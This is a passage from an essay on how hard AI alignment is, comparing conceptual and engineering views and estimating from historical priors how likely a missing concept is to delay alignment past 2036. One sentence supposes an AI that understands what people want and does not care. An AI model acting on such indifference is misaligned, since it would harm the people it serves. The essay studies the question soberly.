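A prior from the history of concepts is useful only if alignment still needs a new concept. The 2026 post starts from a diagram by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, which ranks the possible difficulty of alignment on a scale from trivial to impossible, with steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP in between. The author thinks the steps up to Apollo measure the amount of work, while the steps beyond it measure how much a problem depends on a new way of thinking that money and people can't reliably produce.

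He thinks two beliefs would lead someone to rate alignment as harder than Apollo: that much of today's work won't help control an AI far more intelligent than people, and that success depends on an abstract advance that few or no researchers are pursuing. According to the post, this view is common among people who compare alignment with P versus NP. Yudkowsky and Soares defend something close to it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they compare today's study of AI to alchemy. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives one reason for this comparison. Complicated systems often look tidy until someone examines the details, and its author expects the inner workings of language models to be horrifying once we understand them.

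Others think alignment depends mainly on engineering and experiment. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay, points out that nearly all progress in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, has come from experiment, often through crude tricks. It expects alignment to come the same way. The 2026 post largely agrees. It says that safety in most fields comes from adding precautions and fixing failures until the result is safe enough, and it expects alignment to be more like nuclear or aviation safety than cryptography, where a single discovery can matter much more. Its rough estimate is that the work is about 10 per cent done, or perhaps 20 per cent leaving out the more routine parts.

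His best evidence is that some old conceptual worries have become less serious. Researchers once feared that nobody could describe human values to a machine in enough detail, or that an AI would think in concepts too alien for us to understand. Language models learn from human writing and can answer subtle questions about what people value. But the post also says that the danger comes from an AI that understands what we want and doesn't care. So progress in getting models to understand our values is only indirect evidence about whether they will act on them.

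Someone who expects alignment to be mostly engineering may still need to estimate how long a missing concept will take, because forming it can be a small part of the labour and still delay the rest. In the post's estimates for steam-engine safety, thermodynamics took 500 to 1,200 of the 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, or at most 8 per cent. But the author thinks nobody could have made steam engines properly safe without most of that theory. He accepts that alignment might need a similar body of theory, though he doubts it.

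Some people reject such priors because they think the past cases are too few or too different. In a comment on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's method, one reader calls the approach "useless", objecting that research has no clear first trial and that the supposed chance of success on that trial tells us nothing about later ones. The 2026 reply about research productivity is a milder objection of the same kind, that old projects are comparable but their years may not be equivalent to ours.

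Davidson anticipated part of this by comparing his model with others in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Those models gave much lower chances at first, but after a few decades they agreed with his to within a factor of two. He also admitted that his reference classes were weak. The conjectures had the best data, but he considered them the least relevant to AGI. The most relevant class, ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, had 11 examples with a median of 75 years. He chose those examples from fields known to have succeeded, a defect the eight concepts share.

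The prior has some use, since someone who refuses to use past cases still has to decide whether ten years is a long or a short time for this kind of work. But uncertainty about the reference class can matter more than the choice of dates. If we are sure that alignment needs a new concept, the consistent estimates of 4, 12 and 32 per cent leave a 68 to 96 per cent chance that the concept will still be missing in 2036. If we think there is only one chance in three that alignment needs one, the chance that a missing concept will still be holding alignment up in 2036 is between 23 and 32 per cent. Changing the dates then moves the answer by nine percentage points, while becoming sure that the concept is needed would move it by at least 45.
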